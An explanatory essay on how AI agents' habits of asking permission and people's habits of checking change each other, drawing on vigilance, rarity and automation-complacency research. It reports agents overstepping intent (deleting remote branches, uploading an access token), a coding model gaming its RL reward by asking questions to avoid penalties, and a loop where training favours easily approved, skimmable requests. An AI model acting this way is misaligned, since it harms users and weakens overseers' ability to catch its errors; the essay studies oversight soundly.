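# How an AI's habit of deferring and a person's habit of checking change each other over repeated use

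## What does it mean for an AI to defer and for a person to keep checking?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line, a mailbox or a payment system, that works out its own steps toward a goal and carries them out. Some of those steps can do damage, so companies that deploy agents usually keep a person in a position to stop them. Whether that person can actually do so depends on the AI's habit of deferring and the person's habit of checking. An AI defers when it hands a decision to a person, or asks before acting, instead of deciding alone. Checking means examining a proposed action or a finished output closely enough to be able to catch an error.

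Both habits change with use, and each affects how the other changes. A person who gets forty requests a day from an AI reads them differently from a person who gets two. An AI trained on a person's replies learns from them even if the person answered without thinking. Researchers use the word co-adaptation when two parties each change their behaviour in response to changes in the other's.

### A coding agent and a developer

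Suppose a software developer works with a coding agent that takes 200 actions a day, such as opening and editing files, running tests and pushing changes to a shared repository. Two of these actions are harmful, and the developer can review any of the 200.

Two hundred actions is a realistic number. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent Claude Code, reports that a typical session has about four user prompts, each setting off around ten actions, so 200 actions is roughly five sessions. The two harmful actions are an assumption to keep the arithmetic easy. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples of such actions from the company's internal incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a remote code repository, another uploaded an engineer's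 access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to run a migration on a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to an overeager model taking initiative in a way the user did not intend.

Now suppose the agent asks about 20 of its 200 actions, including both harmful ones. It decides the other 180 alone, so its coverage (the share of cases the AI decides alone) is 90%. Its request precision, the share of requests that concern something harmful or wrong, is 10%. If the developer stops one of the two harmful actions, the catch rate is 50%. The catch rate counts only harmful actions that someone brought to the developer. If the agent had asked about only one of the two and the developer had stopped it, the catch rate would be 100%, even though the other harmful action went ahead.

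### What counts as deferral

An agent may check with the user because it was trained to, or because the software around it forces a stop. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes both. Users can require approval for certain actions, and the rule applies regardless of the model's judgment. Anthropic also trains the model on ambiguous situations, rewarding it for pausing instead of assuming. The model has to learn when to pause, and it can learn this badly. An agent loses most of its usefulness if it pauses at every question, but will sometimes do what nobody wanted if it never pauses.

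Requests for permission are also only a small part of what agents ask. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code most often stopped by itself to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 11% of stops were to get approval before an action.

An agent defers when it returns a decision to the person, which is different from obeying an instruction. If a developer types "clean up old branches" and the agent immediately deletes every remote branch that matches a pattern, it has arguably obeyed, but it has not deferred. If it first asks whether remote branches are included, it has deferred but not yet carried out the instruction. An agent that follows an order never to ask questions is perfectly obedient and defers on nothing. An agent may also defer without obeying, by declining an instruction and explaining its worry so that the person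 can decide.

Deferring is also different from flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite evidence that sycophantic models validate users more often than other people would, and that users trust these models more. A sycophantic agent might constantly ask for approval but word each request so that "yes" is the comfortable answer. This would leave the decisions to the person but make it harder to decide well.

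### The four combinations

For any single action, the agent either asks or acts, and the developer either checks or doesn't.

| | The developer checks | The developer does not check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks first | The developer can stop a harmful action before it happens, at the cost of time spent on requests about harmless ones. | The action goes ahead, with a person's approval on record. |
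| The agent acts alone | The developer can interrupt the agent or undo its work, if the damage is of a kind anyone can undo. | Nobody looks. Harm comes to light later through its effects, or never. |

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) formalises a stricter version of these combinations, in which the agent's actions can change only if the agent asks and the person checks. The developer in the example can also correct some actions afterwards, because most coding work is reversible. Anthropic's autonomy study classed 0.8% of agent actions on its public API as apparently irreversible. If the developer's agent were typical, one or two of its 200 actions a day would be irreversible, and checking those afterwards would be too late.

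The bottom right cell is fine for the 198 harmless actions. Reading all 200 at a minute each would take more than three hours, and the developer has other work. Only the two harmful actions are a problem, and the problem becomes serious only if such actions go unexamined day after day. That lasting state is neglect, and it can arise in two ways.

In the silent form, the AI does not ask. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a familiar way of reaching this form, in which the person first approves each action, then monitors a stream of actions, and finally reads a summary afterwards. In the table, this path starts in the top left cell, goes down, and then goes right. The formal procedure changes at each step, so anyone who looks at the settings can see the shift.

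In the other form, the AI still asks and the person still approves, but without reading. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI and repeatedly heard that people kept prompting and approving while attending only to whether the final result worked. One participant had examined the output at first and then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some let their attention lapse on purpose, and another said that when busy they might not even notice. The interviewers had asked for occasions when people accepted output without careful evaluation, so the interviews show that this happens but not how often.

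Approval records are a poor guide to whether a person is still checking. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. If 2 of 200 actions were bad, a developer who read every action carefully and made no mistakes would approve 198, or 99%. A careless developer would leave nearly the same record. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) makes the related point that recorded acceptance does not establish that the accepted work is correct. To tell the two developers apart, somebody has to know which actions were bad. An organisation can use a seeded test for this, placing a known error in the reviewer's normal stream of work and seeing whether the reviewer stops it.

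### Complacency and automation bias

A developer may let a harmful action through because they never looked, or because they looked and believed the agent anyway. Psychologists have separate names for these two failures.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) finds that definitions mostly agree on three elements: a person monitors an automated system, monitors it less than some norm requires, and performance fails as a result. The third element is contested because some researchers infer complacency only after an error has got through, while others object to defining complacency by its consequences and instead compare the person's rate of monitoring with an optimal rate. That optimal rate is hard to determine. If a developer would need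 three hours of reading to prevent two harmful actions that each take an hour to repair, skipping most of the reading would not be complacent. If one of those actions would wipe a customer database, the reading would be worth the time. The paper also stresses that complacency tends to appear when other tasks compete for attention, as they often do during a developer's working day.

Approval fatigue is complacency caused by repeated permission prompts. After many similar requests, people approve by habit, without reading. Anthropic's engineers use the term when discussing their own product. Gomes and McPeak, writing for Cursor, a rival maker of coding tools, also observe that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

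Automation bias is following a wrong recommendation from an automated system. For example, an agent asks a developer to approve deleting a branch. The developer notices that the branch name looks current, but approves the deletion because the agent's summary describes the branch as already merged. The developer needed a source of information other than the agent's account, so looking at the request for longer would not have helped.

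The literature doesn't always distinguish automation bias from complacency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias broadly, as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. This includes both acting on incorrect advice and overlooking problems that a system failed to flag, and the second looks a lot like complacency. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) draws a more useful distinction, treating complacency as a matter of where attention goes and automation bias as deferring to wrong advice. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* cites a 2010 review by the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey, who found both effects in novices and experts, and found that training alone does not prevent the errors automation bias produces.

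### Minutes, weeks and model versions

Over the minutes or hours of one session, the person does nearly all the adapting. Their attention flags, and they detect fewer rare signals as a monitoring task goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed during the session. The agent's behavior can still change in a shallow way, because its input includes the conversation so far and it will usually comply if the developer tells it to stop asking.

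Over weeks of using one system, a person forms a view of how reliable it is. Trust calibration is the match between how much someone relies on a system and how reliable it actually is. In Anthropic's autonomy study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may well be right, but the people who reach 750 sessions could have differed from the others from the start, and an interruption count does not show how many harmful actions went uninterrupted.

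Over those weeks, the user or the company mostly changes the AI's settings rather than the AI itself. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic began making an automated classifier the default reviewer for most Claude Code users, in place of most permission prompts.

Both the AI and the person can adapt across model versions, because developers may train the next model on how people treated the last one. Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential loop in which a tired overseer approves quickly, the company counts the approval as a success, and training then favours whatever wins quick approval, such as confident summaries, less friction and plans that are easy to skim, which makes the next overseer's checking worse. The researchers argue for this loop from known mechanisms and do not measure it.

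Training a model on users' reactions can make it defer more often for reasons unrelated to the risk to the user. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, on users' live reactions through reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer learned to respond to risky tasks with clarifying questions, because it could not be penalised for code it did not write. Its rate of editing would have fallen steeply if the engineers had not noticed the problem in monitoring and changed the reward.

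Training on user feedback can also teach a model to stay silent more often. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain trained a code-completion model on which suggestions users accepted and rejected. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Learning to stay silent would be riskier in an agent, because an agent that doesn't ask goes ahead and acts, while a completion model that stays silent does nothing.

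Cursor can ship a new version of Composer as often as every five hours, so the model may go through dozens of versions while a developer is still forming an opinion of it. Change between versions is therefore not always the slowest of these time scales.

### Correction or reinforcement

Do the two adjustments correct each other, or reinforce each other?

In a hopeful scenario, the developer starts checking less carefully, a harmful action gets through, and the shock restores the developer's attention. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees, who found that an AI had cited a nonexistent article, said the failure "snapped me out of it". If training also penalises the agent for the incident, the agent asks more often about actions of that kind. Its requests become more worth reading, and the developer reads them.

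In the pessimistic case, the agent again asks about many harmless things, so the developer stops reading the requests and approves the harmful deletion. Unless someone later traces the damage to that approval, the training data will include it as a deletion that a person was happy with, which gives the next version less reason to ask about deletions. The developer sees fewer requests and no visible trouble, concludes that the agent has become more reliable, and relaxes further.

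Both stories are plausible, and I doubt that anyone could choose between them by reflection. It would help to measure the developer's catch rate every month and the agent's coverage and request precision in every version. The measurements also have to show which of the two changed. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) recommends periodic tests with a fixed model or without AI, to distinguish change in the person from change in the system and in their joint performance. If the catch rate falls while the model stays the same, the developer has changed, but if it falls just after an update, the new model may be making errors that are harder to see.

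Few studies are built this way. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that existing methods of evaluation and training assume fixed human preferences, though people's goals shift over months of use. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works and recorded who adapts in each. Neither side adapts in 23 of them, only the human adapts in 12, only the AI in 8, and both in 7. Only 11 follow the interaction beyond a single episode. These proportions are rough, because the reviewers aimed more to cover the range of mechanisms than to count every study, but the imbalance is large.

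Studies in which both sides adapt also tend to concern things other than deferring and checking. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review that sorts experiments into one-way and two-way adaptation, includes among its two-way cases a marble-maze experiment that measured performance and training time. The mutual cases that Moghaddam and Alipour describe include people and robots learning a task together and an AI mediator moving a group toward agreement. None of their cases involves a person deciding, many times a day, whether to let an agent go ahead.

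## Why do people notice fewer errors the longer they monitor something that works?

A developer may let an AI agent's harmful action through for any of three reasons, which psychologists study separately. The developer may have been watching for too long (the vigilance decrement), may have met so few harmful actions that they no longer expect one (the rarity effect), or may have concluded from the agent's good record that it needs little watching (automation complacency). All three can happen at once on an ordinary working day, but they have different remedies. For example, a break can restore a tired watcher, but it doesn't make harmful actions any less rare.

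### Time on watch

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. Although they were highly trained and motivated, they missed more blips the longer they watched. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, recounts how the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In experiments published in 1948, Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a clock face in steps and report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour watch, then declined more slowly. In the many experiments that followed, the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

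According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of vigilance research, Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in detection. Urging people to pay special attention had no effect. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

Psychologists still disagree about why people detect less the longer they watch. One account is that monitoring uses up mental resources faster than the watcher can replace them. This fits the finding that people detect fewer signals, and their detection usually declines more steeply over time, when the harmless events between signals come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. The underload account is that too little happens to keep people engaged. In its favour, Adams and his associates found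 little or no decline when people watched between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours, although the watchers missed plenty of signals throughout. But Jerison found a much steeper decline when people watched three displays.

Mind wandering is a related explanation. Bored people start thinking about something else and take in less of what is in front of them. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes a simulator study in which pilots who had handed more of the flying to automation, and had no interaction with it, tended to think about unrelated matters instead of planning the flight ahead. Mackworth's telephone call seems to favour this explanation over depletion, since taking a call isn't much of a rest but would interrupt a daydream.

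Practice can also prevent the decline, at least for simple signals. Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until detection became automatic, and their performance then held steady through the session. Judging whether a shell command does what its user wanted probably never becomes that automatic.

### Sensitivity, criterion and inattention

People may detect fewer errors because they see less well, have become more reluctant to report errors, or have stopped looking. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, helps distinguish these explanations.

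Suppose every action the coding agent proposes leaves the developer with an impression of how suspicious it looks, and that this impression has a score. Harmless actions score 0 on average and harmful ones score 2, with both kinds scattered around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the developer's sensitivity, written d′. Here it is 2. The developer also needs a criterion, a score above which they stop the action. Starting from a criterion of 1, their performance can get worse in several ways:

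| What changes | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (sensitivity 2, criterion 1) | 84% | 16% |
| Sensitivity falls to 1 | 50% | 16% |
| Criterion rises to 2 | 50% | 2% |
| The developer's mind is elsewhere for half the actions | 42% | 8% |

The catch rate is the same in the second and third rows, so a researcher needs the false alarms to tell them apart. In the last row, a researcher who assumed constant attention would calculate a sensitivity of about 1.2 and a criterion of about 1.4, and would report that both had got worse when neither had changed.

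Researchers have disagreed about whether the vigilance decrement comes from a stricter criterion for reporting a signal or from reduced sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from non-signals. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory attributed it to a stricter criterion, while Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. Swets reviewed the evidence in 1977 and concluded that the criterion consistently gets stricter, while sensitivity usually stays stable and falls by around 20% when it falls at all. Parasuraman then showed in 1979 that sensitivity fell in tasks where events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a remembered standard. In a 1995 meta-analysis, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority, with an average effect size of 0.73. *The vigilance decrement* gives reasons to doubt these sensitivity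 losses, including that many experiments produced very few false alarms and that people may just have stopped attending for part of the watch.

Events in Parasuraman's fast condition came 30 times a minute. Approval prompts come much more slowly, and at slow rates most researchers have found that people adopt a stricter criterion over time but lose no sensitivity. If that carries over, a developer late in a session can still recognise a harmful action, but either needs stronger evidence before stopping it or isn't reading carefully. None of these experiments had people monitor AI output, and reading a proposed code change is a very different task from watching a clock hand.

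### Rare targets

Targets are rare in airport baggage and mammograms, but in most laboratory studies of visual search, half or all of the displays contained one. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) made targets rare in the laboratory and found that people became much more likely to miss them. This rarity effect depends on how often targets appear, regardless of how long the session lasts. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates of 40% or more for untrained people in some experiments where targets appear in 10% of displays or fewer. It also cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though their targets are hard to see as well as rare.

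The developer from the example shows how this can happen with no loss of eyesight. If half of all actions were harmful, a criterion of 1 would give the fewest mistakes overall. But only 2 of the agent's 200 daily actions are harmful, so a developer who kept that criterion would stop about 31 harmless actions a day. The criterion that minimises the total number of mistakes is

d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′,

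where p is the proportion of harmful actions and ln is the natural logarithm. For p = 1% this comes to 3.3. The developer now raises a false alarm about once every ten days and makes around two mistakes a day instead of 32. They also stop only 10% of the harmful actions.

The formula treats a miss as no worse than a false alarm. If a miss were 99 times as bad, the best criterion would go back to 1.

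Real observers shift in the direction the formula predicts. In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the proportion of signals from 2% to 36% and found that detections and false alarms both rose as signals became more common. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) describes the same pattern in visual search and adds that when targets are rare, people give up sooner on displays without one. Eye-tracking studies have found that people often never look directly at a rare target, and when they do, they are more likely to dismiss it than they would a common one. Some laboratory misses are hasty responses that people correct if they get a chance to change their last answer.

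People miss more items as those items become rarer, even well below 1%. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, used millions of searches to study extremely rare items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players searching for illegal items found 92% of those whose kind appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those whose kind appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players had also had less chance to learn what the rarest items looked like, so expectation may not explain the whole gap. Something similar would apply to people monitoring coding agents, because even if 1% of an agent's actions are harmful, any particular kind of harmful action, such as uploading an access token, will be far rarer.

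Mind wandering may also explain part of the rarity effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a T among L shapes. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, people reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and once the researchers accounted for this, rarity added little to their predictions of misses.

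The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The statistical model that best fit the missed targets included no effect of rarity, even on mind wandering, which is hard to reconcile with the extra misses in the low-prevalence group. The researchers settle on a mixed account in which rarity makes minds wander and also has some direct effect on misses. Because they couldn't assign people to mind-wander, tiredness or low motivation might have caused both the wandering and the misses.

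The rarity effect is hard to eliminate. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing people to slow down and having them search in pairs. The only one that raised detection of rare targets was adding bursts of displays in which targets were common and people received feedback, and it also raised false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) tests a version of this in which probes, displays with known targets, are scattered through the session, again with feedback. People missed fewer rare targets, but the benefit depended on how often the probes contained the same target, so practice with planted Ts improves detection of Ts but not necessarily of Os.

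According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who first practise with frequent signals go on to detect more signals than people who start with rare ones, however often signals appear later.

### A machine that does the job first

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested whether people would notice malfunctions that a computer missed. In a simple flight simulation, 40 people steered and managed fuel by hand while the computer monitored a set of gauges and dealt with malfunctions.

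*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the design in more detail, with 24 adults as participants. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. The computer always caught 14 (87.5%) for some participants and always caught 9 (56.25%) for others. For the rest, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. The experimenters told everyone to focus on steering and fuel, but also warned that the automation was imperfect and that they had to supervise it.

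The two groups did about equally well in the first block. After the fourth, people with the changeable computer were catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while people with the steady computer still caught few. It made no difference whether the steady computer was good or bad. People who had seven malfunctions to catch in each block did no better than people who had two, so the rarity of failures can't explain the result. The researchers think people form a fixed view of a system when it behaves the same way every time, and then stop revising it.

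Experiments have produced conflicting results about the level of reliability. Merritt and colleagues cite several in which people became more complacent when systems were more reliable. The steady computer in the 1992 experiment also missed at least one malfunction in eight, which would be a very poor record for a coding agent, so the experiment provides little evidence about systems that fail once in a hundred or a thousand actions.

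Gouraud and colleagues note that the complacency effect disappeared when people had no job other than watching the gauges. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) therefore explains the effect mainly through attention. People give their attention to the tasks they have to do by hand, and the automated task gets what is left. Merritt and colleagues report that two attempts to fix this by moving the automated display to the middle of the screen failed, so the problem isn't only where people look.

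Changing the computer's error rate every ten minutes kept people alert throughout. A complete breakdown helped less. When the computer stopped catching anything in the last 20 minutes of the 1992 experiment, the people who had worked with the steady version improved but never caught up with those who had worked with the changing one. The simulation may have encouraged their complacency. It gave feedback when people caught a malfunction, but if they missed one, it corrected the fault without notice after ten seconds, so they could do badly for two hours and not find out.

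### Learned carelessness

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe how complacency could build up gradually. When the aid gives good advice, its user trusts it more and checks it a little less. If nothing bad happens, the saved effort is a small reward that makes the next skipped check more likely. They compare this loop to what other researchers had named "learned carelessness". In a second, opposing loop, trust drops when the aid fails, and people go back to checking. Manzey and colleagues expected one failure to outweigh many successes, and their results supported this.

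The second loop has few chances to operate. If 1% of an agent's actions are harmful and a developer skips checks at random, the chance of having let a harmful action through reaches about 50% only after 69 skipped checks. The developer grows more confident that skipping is fine with each harmless action, and a harmful one will reduce that confidence only if they find out about it and connect it to the check they skipped.

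To see how people's checking changed, the researchers had engineering students supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis, which the students could verify by opening the relevant readings. In the first experiment, with 56 students, checking declined less than one might expect from the theory. Over time the students stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, but they kept opening more than 90% of the ones they needed. They left checks incomplete mainly on the most complex faults, where verification took the most work, and especially when they had the most highly automated aid.

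Even so, up to half of the students with an aid accepted its first wrong diagnosis. Of the 18 who did, 7 had skipped necessary checks. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed but followed the aid even though the readings clearly contradicted it. Students who caught the error spent noticeably longer on the contradictory readings, while those who missed it went through them at their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". If a reviewer failed in the same way, a log of the files they opened would still make them look diligent.

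In a second experiment, with 88 students, the aid gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before the critical error. Half the students had already seen it fail once at the start. After the critical error, the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked students what they had looked at and what it had shown. The answers suggested that students made the same mistake for three different reasons. Some had not checked fully, some had looked without taking the information in, and some knew about the contradiction but trusted the aid anyway. Telling people to check more would address only the first reason.

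In this simulation, students could see when they had ordered the wrong repair, because a warning light stayed red until they found the right one. That visibility favours the loop that restores checking. By contrast, a developer whose agent has deleted the wrong branch may see no sign of the error for weeks.

### Trust, daydreaming and understanding

If people relax because a system is reliable, their minds should wander more when it makes fewer errors. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018) tested this with 16 volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. Each supervised an autopilot steering a drone around obstacles, in two sessions of around 50 minutes on separate days. The autopilot chose the wrong side in 40% of encounters in one session and 7% in the other. About every two minutes, participants answered a prompt about where their attention was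 and how much they trusted the system.

The volunteers clearly noticed the difference in reliability, with average trust of 3.8 out of 5 in the better autopilot and 2.9 in the worse one. But they daydreamed about equally often with both. Thoughts unrelated to the task rose from 30% of reports in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten, regardless of reliability, and did not vary with trust. People's minds seem to wander more the longer they spend on a task, even when the machine needs watching.

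The experiment is small, though, and the researchers point out that complacency may take more than an hour to develop. The volunteers also had no other task, and Parasuraman's complacency effect disappeared under that condition too. So the result may fit the earlier work better than it first appears. Complacency could come mostly from attending to other tasks, and mind wandering could be a separate lapse in which attention goes to nothing useful.

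People who have worked with the same automation for years behave differently from laboratory volunteers. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed 21 British railway signallers at work, each with at least five years' experience of an automatic train-routing system. An observer recorded each signaller's activity every five seconds for 90 minutes at a time. On average, the signallers spent 48% of the time monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or reading a newspaper. None left the workstation for as long as three minutes.

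The signallers' trust was related to how often they intervened, but not to how much they monitored. Those who intervened least were more likely to agree that they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions. Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding matters more to trust in real workplaces than laboratory studies of reliability suggest. But they compared groups of between five and eight people on 19 questionnaire statements, so a few differences could be chance. All the signallers also used the same, highly reliable system, so reliability could explain little of the difference in their trust. Balfe and colleagues did not measure how many bad routing decisions the signallers missed.

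The observations suggest how people might monitor a reliable system for years without watching it constantly. Signallers sat up and watched closely around the times they intervened, and leaned back when they expected little to go wrong. To do this well, they had to know when the system was likely to make a poor choice.

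## When does a person decide that checking is no longer worth it?

Skipping a check is sometimes reasonable. The railway signallers whom Balfe and colleagues observed spent about a fifth of their time on things other than signalling, and they may have been right to, since the automation rarely needed them. A check takes time, and checking a harmless action yields only a little more evidence that the AI is reliable. Checking can therefore be treated as a choice whose merit depends on how long the check takes and how likely the action is to be harmful.

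A check is worth making when

p × H > c,

where p is the chance that the action contains an error the person would catch, H is the harm they would prevent by catching it, and c is the cost of the check. Say the developer needs half a minute to read an action and 50 minutes to repair the damage from a harmful one. Reading then pays if it catches a harmful action more than 1% of the time. With 2 harmful actions in 200, a developer who never missed anything would exactly break even. If the damage took a working week to repair, checking would pay even at one harmful action in 4,800.

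Only errors that the person would catch count towards p. A developer who recognises half of the harmful actions they read gets half the benefit from each check, so harmful actions have to be twice as common before reading is worth the time. People who are bad at reviewing therefore have a reason to review less.

H depends on who bears the damage. If the developer bears a tenth of it and customers bear the rest, the developer breaks even at 10% instead of 1%. An amount of checking that is sensible for the developer could therefore be far too little for the customers.

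### Moray's objection

The psychologist Neville Moray made a similar objection to calling people complacent. Someone who monitors a very reliable system should look at it only rarely, and will then miss some of its few failures. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on why people rely on machines, Lee and See (2004) call this "eutactic" monitoring, which balances the effort of looking against the probability of a failure.

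On this view, a missed failure doesn't prove complacency unless the critic can state the best rate of checking and show that the person checked less often. Moray and Inagaki wrote in 2000, in a passage that Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes, that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

The objection has some force against the flight-simulator experiments of Parasuraman and colleagues, in which a missed malfunction had no visible consequence, so H was close to zero. But someone weighing the effort of checking against its benefits would have watched the less reliable of the two constant-reliability computers more closely, and participants did no better with it. Perhaps the stakes were too low to make either worth watching, but that makes it hard to explain why people whose computer varied in reliability did so much better.

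*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates an optimal checking rate for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. It assigns a cost to each way of dividing attention. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored at greater cost but became more efficient, which isn't what one would expect if they were growing complacent. Oddly, the model's best strategy was the same regardless of the automation's reliability, whereas in the condition above a lower p always weakens the case for checking. Whether a person counts as complacent seems to depend a good deal on the costs the researcher chooses.

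### Trust as an estimate of reliability

The developer knows c roughly and can guess at H, but has to learn p from experience with the agent. In practice, people often go by trust, which Lee and See define as an attitude, roughly the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour, and it also depends on things such as workload and self-confidence. For example, Lee and Moray found in 1994 that people tended to control a simulated plant by hand when they had more confidence in themselves than trust in the automatic controller.

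A developer may trust agents about the right amount on average, but trust one that errs once in 50 actions almost as much as one that errs once in 5,000. Lee and See call this poor resolution. They also describe two kinds of specificity. Trust has functional specificity when a person trusts a system separately for each of its functions, such as writing tests and deleting branches. It has temporal specificity when it changes with the system's reliability, for example after an update.

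People can show functional specificity, trusting each part of a system separately, at least with simple machinery. Lee and See cite experiments in which a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar but independent ones. This habit would help the developer, because some actions can do much more harm than others. It might be worth checking every file deletion but no file reads. But the developer then has to learn a separate p for each kind of action, with much less evidence about each.

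Trust also affects what evidence people get. They mostly learn about automation by relying on it, so someone who distrusts a system and stops using it will see little that could change their mind. People monitor automation less when they trust it highly, so they may miss its occasional failures and come to trust it even more. Two developers who start with slightly different levels of trust could end up with one doing everything by hand and the other approving everything.

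People with a trusting disposition don't necessarily check less carefully. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53% of the failures of a system whose reliability stayed constant, compared with 19% for low scorers. Trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular system, an explanation Lee and See think deserves more research.

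### How trust rises and falls

A person's trust in automation depends partly on their earlier trust. In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant over three days, and a pump failed on trials 26 and 40. Their trust rose slowly while the pump worked, dropped sharply after each fault, and took time to recover. A statistical model that included the effect of past trust later accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how people relied on the automation.

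Failures also change trust more than successes do. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, had 75 people pick which of two pictures they had seen before, with advice from an algorithm that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. After each of 40 choices, people learned whether their answer was right and rated their trust from 0 to 100. Correct advice raised trust by 1 to 2 points on average, and wrong advice lowered it by around 4 or 5.

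Among people whose own first answer was right, wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points if they followed it into an error but only 3.7 if they ignored it. Similarly, a developer whose checking catches a harmful action may forgive the agent too easily because they avoided the bad outcome.

The difference between how much successes raised trust and how much failures lowered it was larger among professionals doing something close to their own work. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) had 50 licensed pharmacists judge whether images of filled prescriptions matched a reference image. The researchers chose images on which the AI assistant was right only about 79% of the time. Trust rose by 3 points on average when the AI was right and fell by nearly 16 when it was wrong, and both changes shrank with repetition. Judging from the averages,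 trust also fell more when the AI rejected a correct prescription (16 to 18 points) than when it accepted an incorrect one (10 to 13 points), although accepting the wrong drug is the error that could hurt a patient.

Participants in both experiments received feedback after every trial, but a developer gets feedback only on actions they check or whose effects they later see.

People's first impressions of a system can persist despite much later evidence. Lee and See report that people who first used a system when it was unreliable trusted and relied on it less, even after it had improved. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, tested this with 80 people. Participants judged whether images with a 51 to 49 color split were mostly orange or blue, with advice from an automated assistant. For one group, the assistant's reliability rose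 from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points, with 50 trials at each step. For the other group, it fell from 100% to 50%. Everyone learned the correct answer after each trial.

The researchers expected trust to rise and fall with the assistant's reliability, but it stayed flat in both groups. People who had started with the perfect assistant trusted it more throughout, even when its advice was no better than a coin toss. Their accuracy fell as the assistant got worse, which suggests they were still following its advice.

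These results are hard to reconcile with those of Yang and colleagues, whose participants ended with average trust of 57, 74 and 82 in algorithms that were 70%, 80% and 90% reliable. Perhaps people judge a system reasonably well while it stays the same, but fail to revise that judgment when it changes. If so, a developer's existing trust would be unreliable when the model is updated.

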